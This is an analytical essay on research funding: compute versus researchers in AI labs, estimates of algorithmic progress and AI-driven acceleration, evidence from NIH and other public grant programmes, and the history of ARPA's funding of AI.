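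For an ordinary research budget, the first result implies that a company short of chips can make up for at least part of the shortage by hiring researchers. The second implies that the supply of chips limits the pace of research, so hiring faster than that supply grows wastes money. The difference is larger if AI systems supply the labour, because better methods then let the same chips run more AI researchers. In the notation of the idea production function, if chips and labour are substitutes, progress would accelerate without any new chips if λ exceeds β, and the evidence on that is mixed. If they are complements, acceleration would require β to be below zero, which would mean that a fixed team of people was already making discoveries at an ever faster percentage rate. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible.

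I would trust neither number very far.

The underlying data are thin. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year. An error in that fraction would distort the results only if it changed, but in the second version the assumption also keeps the number of frontier experiments constant throughout the data. They admit that this estimate "could be badly wrong". The headcounts include sales staff as well as researchers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively the same in every check they ran, but when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate dropped to 0.89, just inside the range where compute and researchers are complements.

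### Spending shares and the 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, avoid choosing between the two versions. They need only the effect of a small change in each input, which they infer from spending. Suppose a company spends $100 million on research: $30 million on staff, $60 million on experimental compute and $10 million on running AI agents. If the last million spent on chips had produced more progress than the last million spent on salaries, a sensible manager would have moved money from salaries to chips until the last million spent on each produced the same progress. Every extra million then buys the same amount of research effort, whatever it pays for. If 1 per cent more of everything costs $1 million and yields 1 per cent more effort, then 1 per cent more experimental compute costs $600,000 and yields 0.6 per cent more effort, so the elasticity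 of effort with respect to experimental compute is 0.6, the same as its share of spending.

Multiplying each input's growth by its share and adding the results also gives the growth of total research effort. If staff grow by 10 per cent, experimental compute by 30 per cent and AI agents by 50 per cent, effort grows by 3 + 18 + 5 = 26 per cent.

Applied to the accounts above, this method gives compute a far larger role than Douglas and Verstyuk did when they set its elasticity at 0.20. Compute took 75 per cent of combined spending on research compute and staff at MiniMax and 72 per cent at Z.ai. The true shares are probably higher, because some of those staff do no research. But the method assumes that managers spend well. If they do not, the shares reflect only what managers believe about the value of compute and researchers. The shares also apply only to small changes. In the table of σ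 values, the rows for 2, 1 and 0.5 all start with the budget split equally between compute and researchers, but a hundredfold increase in researchers multiplies output by 30, 10 and 2 respectively.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to ask whether AI's help with AI research could make progress speed up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

1. They assume that the efficiency of methods and the inputs to research have both been tripling each year, so 1 per cent more research effort eventually yields about 1 per cent more efficiency.
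2. From the relation between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they estimate that 1 per cent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. The unknown quantity is how much research effort rises with each extra point.

The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than the 1 per cent that produced them. Each full point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent (1 ÷ 0.065).

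To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues took the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, whereas early in 2025 the effect was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, because people overrate their own speed and staff time is only one input to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point.

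The calculation is less reassuring about the present than about the average since 2025. If productivity had stayed flat for the first eight points and then quadrupled over the last eight, its recent growth would be 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the effect has probably been growing. The threshold could also be lower. One published estimate for language models, that 1 per cent more research effort yields 1.89 per cent more efficiency, would reduce it to about 8 per cent.

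### Many weak researchers and one strong one

These models treat thinking as a quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can always match an excellent one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The objection also applies to the older argument about talent. If a field needs a few people who can do what others cannot, neither hiring more people nor running a million copies of a weak model will replace them.

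Tadepalli divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work a given amount of compute can do. Because tasks are complements, the ones that only people can do limit how much the others can add. With his central σ of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half of the tasks could raise its research capacity at most sixfold, even with unlimited compute. At 90 per cent, the limit is about 370-fold. Gains in capability without gains in efficiency also fall short, because the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

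He estimated capability growth from METR's time horizons and the spread of task lengths in its tests. On these estimates, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. Capability and efficiency progress each need a return above 1 to sustain an acceleration. His central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of his simulations. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability, because the inputs come from past AI development and are very uncertain. The finding that efficiency had the lower return, which held in 80 per cent of the simulations, is more robust. The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not experimental or training compute, so it cannot be used to test for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for.

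### Gains that appear only at scale

Researchers usually estimate efficiency progress, the least certain input to Tadepalli's result, from the published results of past models. The best-known estimate is that better methods made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

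Their first experiments were ablations, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer with 3.6 million weights, swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most changes made little difference:

- A newer activation function, the rule that determines each unit's output, saved a factor of 1.17.
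- A newer way of marking word order saved 1.44.
- Moving the step that keeps signals within a stable range saved 1.87.
- A better rule for adjusting the weights saved 1.67.
- Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed almost nothing.

Multiplying the separate gains also overstated the combined saving. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the older type of network that reads text in sequence and was standard before 2017. The separate gains multiplied to a 21.7-fold saving, but the measured saving was 7.9-fold. Components work well partly because designers chose them to fit the others, so putting one old part into a new system exaggerates that part's importance. Even including generous estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of splitting text into units, and networks that use only some of their weights at a time, the total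 at small scale was about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

The second set of experiments tested whether the missing gains depend on model size. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million weights and Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, then fitted curves to the best results at each level of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the Transformer's avoidable error by about 19 per cent and the LSTM's by about 14 per cent. This small difference compounds, so the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high error level and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. Based on the fitted curves, the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of compute used in 2017. An early Transformer without the later refinements improved with scale almost as fast as a modern one, so the refinements seem to help about equally at every size.

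Another change that depended on scale was in how to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. Researchers at OpenAI recommended in 2020 putting most of any increase in compute into model size. DeepMind showed in 2022 that model size and training text should grow together. With 100 times more compute, OpenAI's rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the text 3.5 times longer, while DeepMind's makes both about 10 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the older rule's inefficiency from DeepMind's published formula, without training any models.

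For the compute in use in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, a 3.7-fold gain from better division of compute, and a 2.6-fold gain from everything else, or about 3,360-fold in all. Because gains multiply, shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, where the first two changes account for 88 per cent of this total and about 72 per cent of the larger 22,000-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, many small improvements or errors in their own curves.

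Errors in the curves could be large. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the 2023 figure extends their results to roughly 100,000 times more compute. Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by a quarter in either direction gives totals ranging from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, and a harsher test gives a range from 17-fold to more than two million. The LSTMs may also have done worse because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and almost nobody did the same for LSTMs. The small-scale results are more reliable than the extrapolation, which shows that two changes could explain most of the historical gain, not that they did.

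If the extrapolation is roughly right, a good method is worth much more to a company with a large budget. At the scale of the experiments, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods improved efficiency perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's Law would give in hardware. A small laboratory might also test a method that is valuable at larger scales, see a modest gain and drop it. Estimates of the pace of progress would also depend on which models are used for comparison. A series of ever larger Transformers with one fixed improvement appears to gain 63 per cent a year in efficiency compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

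### The Bitter Lesson and its critics

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues for general methods and growing compute, using examples such as chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. His claim is about which ideas last, not that ideas are worthless, and the LSTM experiments fit it well. Refinements added to the Transformer one by one gave small, fixed gains, while the design change that made better use of compute gave a gain that grew with the budget.

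The usual criticism is that human insight has moved into the design of the general methods. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton in 2019 that image-recognition networks work partly because their designers built in the fact that an object remains the same object wherever it appears in a picture. The same experiments support this criticism. They suggest that a company that had stayed with LSTMs in 2023 would have needed at least 352 times more compute to keep up. Training compute for notable models was growing about 4.1-fold a year, so making up the difference would have taken at least four years of that growth. This calculation is as uncertain as the extrapolation behind it, but it is one of the few ways to measure an idea and a compute budget in the same unit.

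A second criticism is that general methods learn from examples that people have to collect, filter or write, and that this work draws on human knowledge. If Millidge is right about how much data matters, some of the progress credited to compute is the result of this careful labour. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, so their experiments cannot settle the question.

### DeepSeek under chip limits

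DeepSeek is the best-known recent example used to argue that ideas matter more than money. US export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, yet its R1 model came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses 4 × 10^25 for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra compute, so the tenfold ratio is uncertain.

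DeepSeek's engineers contributed new methods, including a form of attention that needs less memory and a way of training models by trial and error that takes less computation. Scarcity may have helped, since a company short of chips has more reason to try a risky method that saves them, and loses less if the method fails than a company whose training runs are many times larger. But Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which had far more compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Junior researchers also earn more at OpenAI and Anthropic, around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

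DeepSeek also had OpenAI's o1 as an example when it built R1. Once OpenAI had shown that a model could improve by reasoning at length, several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute. Another way to catch up is distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, which would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Richer rivals can also copy the methods DeepSeek publishes, which help them as much as they helped DeepSeek.

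If followers could simply copy, they would need few experiments and could put most of their research compute into final training. MiniMax put 22.6 per cent into final training, which fits that argument because OpenAI put in only 9.6 per cent. But Z.ai's 12.3 per cent is close to OpenAI's share, and both MiniMax and Z.ai still used more than three-quarters of their research compute for other work. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. The tenfold ratio between R1 and o1 covers only training, so it leaves out whatever DeepSeek spent on the experiments that produced its new methods.

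## What public research grants produce

AI companies' accounts show what their research money buys, but not what would have happened with less of it. Public grants are easier to study because agencies rank applications and fund them in order until the money runs out. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff are usually about equally good, so any later difference between them probably comes from the money. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. The best studies of this kind cover American medical and energy research, not AI.

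### What the winner gains

Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, collected every application, successful or not, for the standard research grant of the NIH, the US medical research funder, between 1980 and 2000. Winning a grant, worth roughly $1.7 million, led to one extra publication over the next five years, a gain of about 7 per cent.

This does not mean that a scientific paper costs $1.7 million. Scientists who narrowly lose a grant rarely close their laboratories, and many find money elsewhere, which the NIH's records don't show. Suppose a laboratory publishes 14 papers in five years with a grant and 10 without one, and the NIH and a private foundation can each fund one laboratory. Laboratory A narrowly beats laboratory B to the NIH grant, and B then wins the foundation's money, which would otherwise have gone to A. Both publish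 14 papers, so comparing them shows no benefit from the NIH grant, even though it raised their combined output from 24 papers to 28.

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funds A, foundation funds B | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| No NIH grant, foundation funds A | 14 | 10 | 24 |

Suppose applicant A wins an NIH grant and applicant B does not. A no longer needs its foundation money, so the money goes to B, who uses it to publish four additional papers. An economist who compares A with B will find that the grant had no effect, because B published the papers it added. This is why the unit of measurement matters, and *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry between 1990 and 2009, notes that earlier research disagreed about which unit is right.

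The effect of a grant therefore depends heavily on what the applicant would have done without it, and also on which applicants are compared. Jacob and Lefgren's result applies to scientists near the cutoff and provides little evidence about those at the top of the ranking, whom almost any budget would fund.

### Patents in companies the NIH never funded

Even a perfect measure of a grant winner's own papers would miss the grant's effects on the people who read them. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) traced NIH funding to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies. They linked grants to the papers that acknowledged them, and those papers to the patents that cited them, regardless of which disease a patent concerned or how long it took to appear.

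Promising fields attract more money, so comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones would give a misleading picture of what grants produce. The NIH's rules made it possible to avoid this problem. Each of its 27 institutes has its own budget, and most are responsible for a group of diseases. But about 180 committees, organised by scientific topic, score the applications, and each institute has to fund its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. For applications near the cutoff, whether they are funded is close to chance.

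Azoulay and colleagues looked at the 25 applications on each side of every institute's cutoff. Suppose that six of these concern cancer and come from the committee on cell signalling. By chance, the institute would be expected to fund three. If it funds five, research on cell signalling in cancer has received a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size of $1.6 million, for reasons that have little to do with its promise. They calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. A windfall in one year did not predict the same area's funding in the years before or after, as one would expect if windfalls were due to luck.

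An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents in that area, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The standard error is 1.37, so a conventional 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3. Simpler regressions on the same data gave estimates between 3.2 and 3.7. These were much more precise, but they are more vulnerable to bias from funders favouring promising areas. The main estimate in an earlier draft (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) was 2.3.

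The count also depends on how credit for a patent is divided among research areas. A typical patent cites about 14 publications, and the main estimates give each area only a fraction of a patent that draws on several. Giving every area full credit, which is appropriate if the company needed all of them, raises the estimate from 2.5 to about 18 patents citing NIH-funded work per $10 million.

Public money might replace research that companies would have paid for. To test this, the economists counted all private patents in related areas, including those that cited no NIH-funded work. Full replacement would have left this total unchanged. The total rose by slightly more than the number of patents that cited NIH work directly, so companies as a group did not cut back their research, though some individual firms may have.

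More than half of the benefit was in disease areas other than the one the grant was for. Separate estimates give 1.4 extra patents in the same disease area and 2.2 in others. Only a small part of the effect came from patents held by the scientists who won the grants. An agency that judged its grants by the winners' patents, or by progress against one disease, would miss most of what the grants produced.

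The same $10 million yields only about 0.08 patents on drugs that have reached late-stage trials or approval, about one for every $125 million. Azoulay and colleagues estimate the stock-market value of the 2.7 patents at about $30 million, which they regard as an upper limit.

### Small companies with nowhere else to go

If a grant's effect depends on the applicant's alternatives, grants should matter most to applicants who have none. The United States sets aside part of its research budget for small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) studied the companies that applied to the Department of Energy's part of the programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. On average, 11 companies apply and fewer than two receive money.

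The first award, up to $150,000 in 2013, pays for about nine months of work to show that an idea is feasible. Winning it raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10 to 19 per cent, according to Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019), a report for the department on more than 4,500 applicants, found that winners had 19 per cent more employees and 15 per cent more revenue than they would have had otherwise. Their patent count, weighted by citations from later patents, rose by about 250 per cent from an average of 12.

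Companies that do well can apply for a second award of up to $1 million. The second award doubled weighted patents from an average of 20 but had no clear effect on staff, pay or revenue. Assuming the maximum award in each case, the first grant produced about 200 weighted patents per million dollars and the second about 20. The second figure is also more likely to be an overestimate, because there were too few applicants to compare companies ranked next to each other and the winners were probably better companies to begin with.

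In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that almost 40 per cent of first-round winners never applied for the second grant, and that the companies which did apply tended to be weaker. The first award was worth more to young companies, and each previous award reduced the effect of the next by about 20 per cent. These results would make sense if a small grant pays for a test that nobody else would fund, because investors find early energy technology very hard to judge and a new company has little to offer a bank as security. Once the test had worked, the company could raise private money, so further public money would make less difference.

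Comparing grant winners with losers can overstate the benefit of grants, because a winner may grow by hiring staff or taking customers from a loser. It can also understate the benefit when grants have spillovers. Cohen et al. (2026), in *America's Seed Fund*, argue that the energy awards encourage complementary innovation by other firms.

### The return to the whole economy

Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that any single programme may not be typical of government research funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) therefore studied it as a whole in *The Returns to Government R&D*. They reviewed the history of every major change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, including the NIH, NASA and the Department of Defense, and kept the changes that were largely unexpected and not obviously connected to the state of the economy.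 They then tracked the economy after each one, using quarterly data from 1948 to 2021.

An unexpected rise in civilian research funding has no clear effect on productivity until 8 to 15 years later. A rise that adds 1 per cent to the government's accumulated stock of research eventually raises business productivity by about 0.2 per cent. Some of this gain comes from schools, roads and power systems, because state and local governments also build more of them after such a rise. Without their contribution, the gain falls to about 0.11 per cent, or 0.06 per cent for civilian research alone.

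Those elasticities are small, but they imply high returns because civilian government research capital has averaged only 3.9 per cent of GDP. Adding 1 per cent to that stock costs about 0.039 per cent of GDP and raises output by about 0.06 per cent, so each dollar added raises annual output by roughly $1.50. Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates of the return range from 140 to 210 per cent, far above what most investments earn. An earlier abstract of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300 per cent, and the range may change again.

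The results for defence research are inconclusive. Possible reasons are that secrecy limits how far its knowledge spreads, that more of it goes into developing particular products, and that its benefits take longer than 15 years to appear. This matters for AI, whose early growth in the United States owed a great deal to military money. The civilian estimate is also a poor guide to AI. Most of the extra civilian dollars went to NASA, with the NIH second, so the return reflects the space race and medicine more than grants for computer science.

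Evidence from other methods supports the size of this return. Fieldhouse and Mertens cite a 2024 study by Dyèvre, who matched federally funded research to the patents of individual companies and concluded that falling government research spending explains about a third of the postwar slowdown in American productivity growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens themselves estimate that civilian government research accounts for at least a fifth of all productivity growth in American business since the war.

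### The price of a new topic

Governments often want to choose the subjects of the research they fund. The NIH lets most applicants propose their own topics, but it also holds one-time competitions on subjects it chooses, each usually offering $2 million to $3 million in total. Myers (2020) used these competitions to measure how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. He looked at who applied, given the money on offer and the distance between the requested topic and each scientist's earlier work.

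Distance in subject mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association, which publishes the journal, summarized the result as showing that researchers generally like to stay in their own area. Getting a scientist to change subject by one standard deviation, a fairly small shift, takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the 2018 draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Together, these figures imply that a grant of about $330,000 a year would have to grow to about $1.3 million.

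In LSE's *Scientist-led or mission-oriented* (2019), Myers describes a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning NIH grants differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. Changing the direction of scientists' research for longer would probably take much more money.

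The 2018 draft of *The Elasticity of Science* judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. The published version (Myers, 2020) is more favourable to directed funding, because targeted competitions seem to attract more productive scientists, whose extra output may more than cover the cost of moving them to a new topic. But an agency that announces a new priority and offers ordinary grants will mostly get applications from people who were already working on it.

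Getting researchers to switch into AI may take less grant money than getting them to switch between medical topics. Many AI methods are public, and company salaries are high enough to attract people without a grant. Nobody has measured this the way Myers did, and switching into specialised subjects where companies pay less, such as the theory of training, could take more grant money.

### When the money goes away

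Soviet scientists lost most of their state support when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. The financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of about $500 to more than 28,000 of them, chosen largely by their publication record. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ina Ganguli compared scientists just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them more likely to stay in science.

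An American grant of $1.7 million produced one extra paper, while a $500 grant doubled a Soviet scientist's output. Prices and salaries explain part of the gap, since $500 was many months' pay in Russia at the time. Most of the rest is probably due to what happened to scientists who didn't get a grant. Rejected Americans kept their jobs and could apply elsewhere, while Soviet scientists without a grant often had to leave research to earn a living. Results from normal years in a rich country therefore probably understate the damage from a sudden, general cut, which also removes other sources of funding.

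*What if NIH had been 40% smaller?* (Azoulay, Clancy and colleagues, 2025) uses the NIH's own priority scores to identify the past grants that a budget 40 per cent smaller would not have covered, then checks which modern medicines are linked to them through patents. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had a patent citing research that those grants had supported, but only a few per cent had a patent that credited such a grant directly. A citation doesn't prove that the drug needed the research, and other funders might have paid for some of it, so the larger figure shows how widely companies use research from these grants, rather than how many drugs would be missing without them.

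More direct evidence comes from universities. A 2023 study by Babina and colleagues found that cuts to federal grants reduced both publications and the founding of high-technology companies.

In 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it would cap what it pays universities for overheads, such as buildings and administration, at 15 per cent on top of each grant. The cap would have taken about $4 billion a year from biomedical research, according to *American science should take a lot more risks*, an Institute for Progress opinion piece that also criticises the old system as too cautious. A federal court blocked the cap, but some universities had already frozen hiring in response.

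The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of US university research in computer science, lost roughly a third of its staff in 2025 and cancelled more than a thousand active grants. The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut the agency from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress refused, and in January 2026 approved about $8.75 billion. This kept the budget nearly intact, but the agency had fewer staff to award grants, and scientists whose grants had been cancelled could not be sure of getting another.

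The budget request kept funding for AI research at about its existing level while cutting nearly all the research around it. Evidence from medicine gives reason to doubt that a field can be protected this way. More than half of the patents that followed NIH grants were in disease areas other than the one funded, and AI has drawn just as heavily on neighbouring fields. Several inventors of backpropagation worked in other fields, and a budget that protected only "AI" would have funded few of them.

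### How far this applies to AI

Federal spending on AI research outside defence is roughly $3 billion a year. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent about twice that on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, an NIH-sized grant of $1.7 million would rent about 97 advanced chips for a year or pay for about 14 hours of a large training run on 60,000 chips.

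Public grants therefore cannot do for frontier models what they did for small energy companies, where $150,000 was enough to find out whether an idea worked. University researchers may also overlook methods like those Gundlach and colleagues describe, which help mainly at large scale. Grants can still pay for theory, new tests of what models can do, and the many ideas worth trying on a small model first. They also help train students whom companies later hire, a benefit that would not appear in Jacob and Lefgren's count of papers or in a company's accounts.

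The size of the drug-patent effect is the result that applies least well to AI. Drug companies patent nearly everything and cite the science behind it, so economists could trace what the grants produced. AI companies often rely on secrecy instead, and rivals can use a published method within days. An AI grant might produce more spillovers than a medical one and leave much less evidence of them. The delay of 8 to 15 years before civilian research raises productivity may also overstate the wait for AI, though part of that delay is the time businesses take to adopt anything new.

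In AI too, the effect of a grant probably depends on what the researcher would do without it. An AI researcher who loses a federal grant can often join a company with far more compute. The research may then go on at the same speed or faster, but its results are less likely to be published. A grant to that person therefore does more to keep the research open and the choice of topic free than to speed up the work. The effect on the work itself should be larger for a researcher whose subject no company wants, or a student who cannot get a company job.

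AI is also starting to change how agencies award grants. A 2026 *PNAS* study by Yifan Qian and colleagues looked for signs of language-model writing in all publicly released NSF and NIH grants, and in proposals to the two agencies from two large universities, including rejected ones. Language-model use rose sharply from 2023. Proposals with heavy use resembled recently funded projects more closely than others did. At the NIH, they were also more likely to be funded, and the funded projects produced more papers, but not more highly cited ones. The study found no such advantage at the NSF.

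These are correlations, and researchers who were already good at winning grants may have adopted the new tools first. If the models do help, they may work by making proposals closer to what a committee already expects. That would make the cutoff a worse guide to quality and shift public money towards familiar topics without any official deciding to do so.

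## Government and foundation funding of AI from 1956 to 2012

For about twenty-five years, the main funder of AI research in the United States chose whom to fund without ranking applications as the NIH does. It gave millions of dollars a year to a few people it trusted, with few conditions, and then tightened the terms in stages. Knowing why patrons pay for research makes it easier to judge what this lightly restricted funding achieved and what harm its withdrawal did. A patron is anyone who pays for research and can influence its direction, such as a ruler, a government agency, a foundation or a company.

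### What patrons gain

In *From Keeping ‘Nature’s Secrets’ to the Institutionalization of ‘Open Science’* (2001), the economic historian Paul David traced the habit of publishing research to the princely courts of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Before then, people who learned something about nature usually kept it to themselves. Alchemists thought such knowledge too dangerous for ordinary people, craftsmen guarded their recipes, and merchants hid new trade routes.

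David distinguishes two reasons why rulers paid scholars. They had practical needs, such as better fortifications or drained land, and they also wanted ornament, because famous poets, artists and astronomers made a court look magnificent. Although a practical discovery may be worth most when nobody else has it, an ornamental one is worthless until other people hear about it, so rulers who paid for prestige wanted their scholars to publish. Galileo, for example, named the moons of Jupiter after the Medici family and urged his patron, the Grand Duke of Tuscany, to send telescopes to other rulers so that they could see the moons for themselves.

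Natural philosophers were also using more mathematics, which few rulers could follow well enough to check. Patrons risked embarrassment if their mathematicians turned out to be frauds, so they left the judging to other mathematicians. Scholars built reputations by writing to each other, setting public puzzles and competing in open contests, and later by election to learned societies. The Royal Society of London (1660) and the French Académie Royale des Sciences (1666) continued these practices.

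Rivalry between courts improved scholars' terms. If two princes each valued having Europe's most famous astronomer at 100 gold coins a year, each would have a reason to bid close to 100, because only one could have him. If they instead wanted a map of the coast, which both could use whoever paid for it, each would have a reason to wait for the other to pay, and the mapmaker might earn very little. Most princes paid too little to keep a scholar to themselves, so scholars looked for several patrons and needed a reputation that reached beyond one court. David credits this competition to Europe's political fragmentation and contrasts it with imperial China, though he gives China only a sentence. His account is an interpretation of one period and can't be tested by experiment.

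Early AI had the same difficulty with expert work that its patrons could not judge. It did not have many rival patrons.

### ARPA's grants

AI took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of government support for computing, the Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop with a $7,500 grant, despite the doubts of one of its directors. Companies paid their own researchers to attend. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell brought the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic, which they had built almost entirely with US Air Force money. A year later, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a spoken agreement. They got a room, two programmers, a secretary and a card-punching machine, and in return they helped supervise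 six graduate students.

IBM, which had helped to launch the field, lost interest. An internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI.

Money for early AI research came from the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later renamed DARPA), which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1962 the agency opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whose motto was "Fund people, not projects!" *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), a history of AI based partly on 45 interviews, reports that his first grant was $2.2 million to MIT in 1963, worth more than $20 million in 2023. Much of it went to Marvin Minsky. Grants of two or three million dollars a year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University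 continued for decades.

These grants covered more than AI. The National Research Council estimates that about a third of an annual budget of $2.3 million at MIT went to AI, with few specific objectives. That is some $770,000 a year, about a hundred times the Rockefeller grant. The rest of the budget supported time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once.

The recipients also helped decide what ARPA would fund next. Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's, recalled meetings at which twenty or thirty grant holders talked about science for a few days and helped the agency plan its next year or two. He also recalled that outsiders thought the system highly political, and that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were "in". Columbia, the University of Texas and other universities outside the favoured few formed a second tier with less money.

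The National Research Council credits this arrangement with creating the main academic centres of AI and training the graduates who took the field to other universities and into companies. Some of the tools were also useful outside AI. Many other programming languages, including Java, later adopted the kind of automatic memory management developed for McCarthy's language LISP. But AI programs mostly worked on toy problems, such as stacking virtual blocks, and researchers seldom showed that their methods would work on larger ones. Each group could keep its own theory of intelligence because no result forced the group to abandon it.

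Relying on one patron was also a weakness, because few AI researchers had an alternative to ARPA, whereas a court scholar who lost one prince could look for another.

### Four withdrawals

Funders cut support for AI several times between 1966 and the early 1990s. People in the field call the two longest periods of low funding and interest "AI winters". The first lasted from roughly 1974 to 1980, and the second from about 1987 into the 1990s.

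Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated 49 selected Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words. The demonstration got favorable press, and the US government, which wanted to read Soviet documents quickly, funded a decade of research. In 1964 the sponsors requested a review from what became known as the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, an executive at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. The committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The government had spent about $20 million by then, and support collapsed after the report.

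Pierce also attacked speech recognition, comparing its appeal in a 1969 letter to a scientific journal to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Koch and Peterson think his criticism largely ended interest in funding computer research on language until 1986. The one exception came in 1971, when Lawrence Roberts, who then ran ARPA's computing office, ignored the advice of a committee under Pierce and committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. Four groups produced systems, and one from Carnegie Mellon, HARPY, may have met the target of recognising a thousand words. But nobody had agreed at the outset exactly how to test the systems. Some managers decided that the programme had failed, and DARPA dropped plans for another five years.

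The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited all basic research funded by the Department of Defense to work of "direct and apparent" use to the armed forces. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War, when many people objected to the military's influence on universities. According to the National Research Council, some computing programmes moved to the National Science Foundation, but AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly shrank. The Defense Department did demand more reports and more tangible results. Popular histories often describe a sharper change, the end of free money for AI.

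The pressure on researchers to justify their work in military terms was uneven. Feigenbaum admitted that he and his colleagues knew almost nothing about the military, and their attempts at justification were so poor that DARPA's staff wrote the text themselves, which the researchers never saw. DARPA grew stricter under George Heilmeier, its director from the mid-1970s. According to Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface*, Heilmeier picked the head of the computing office himself, whereas previous heads had chosen their successors, and the office lost its freedom to support basic research.

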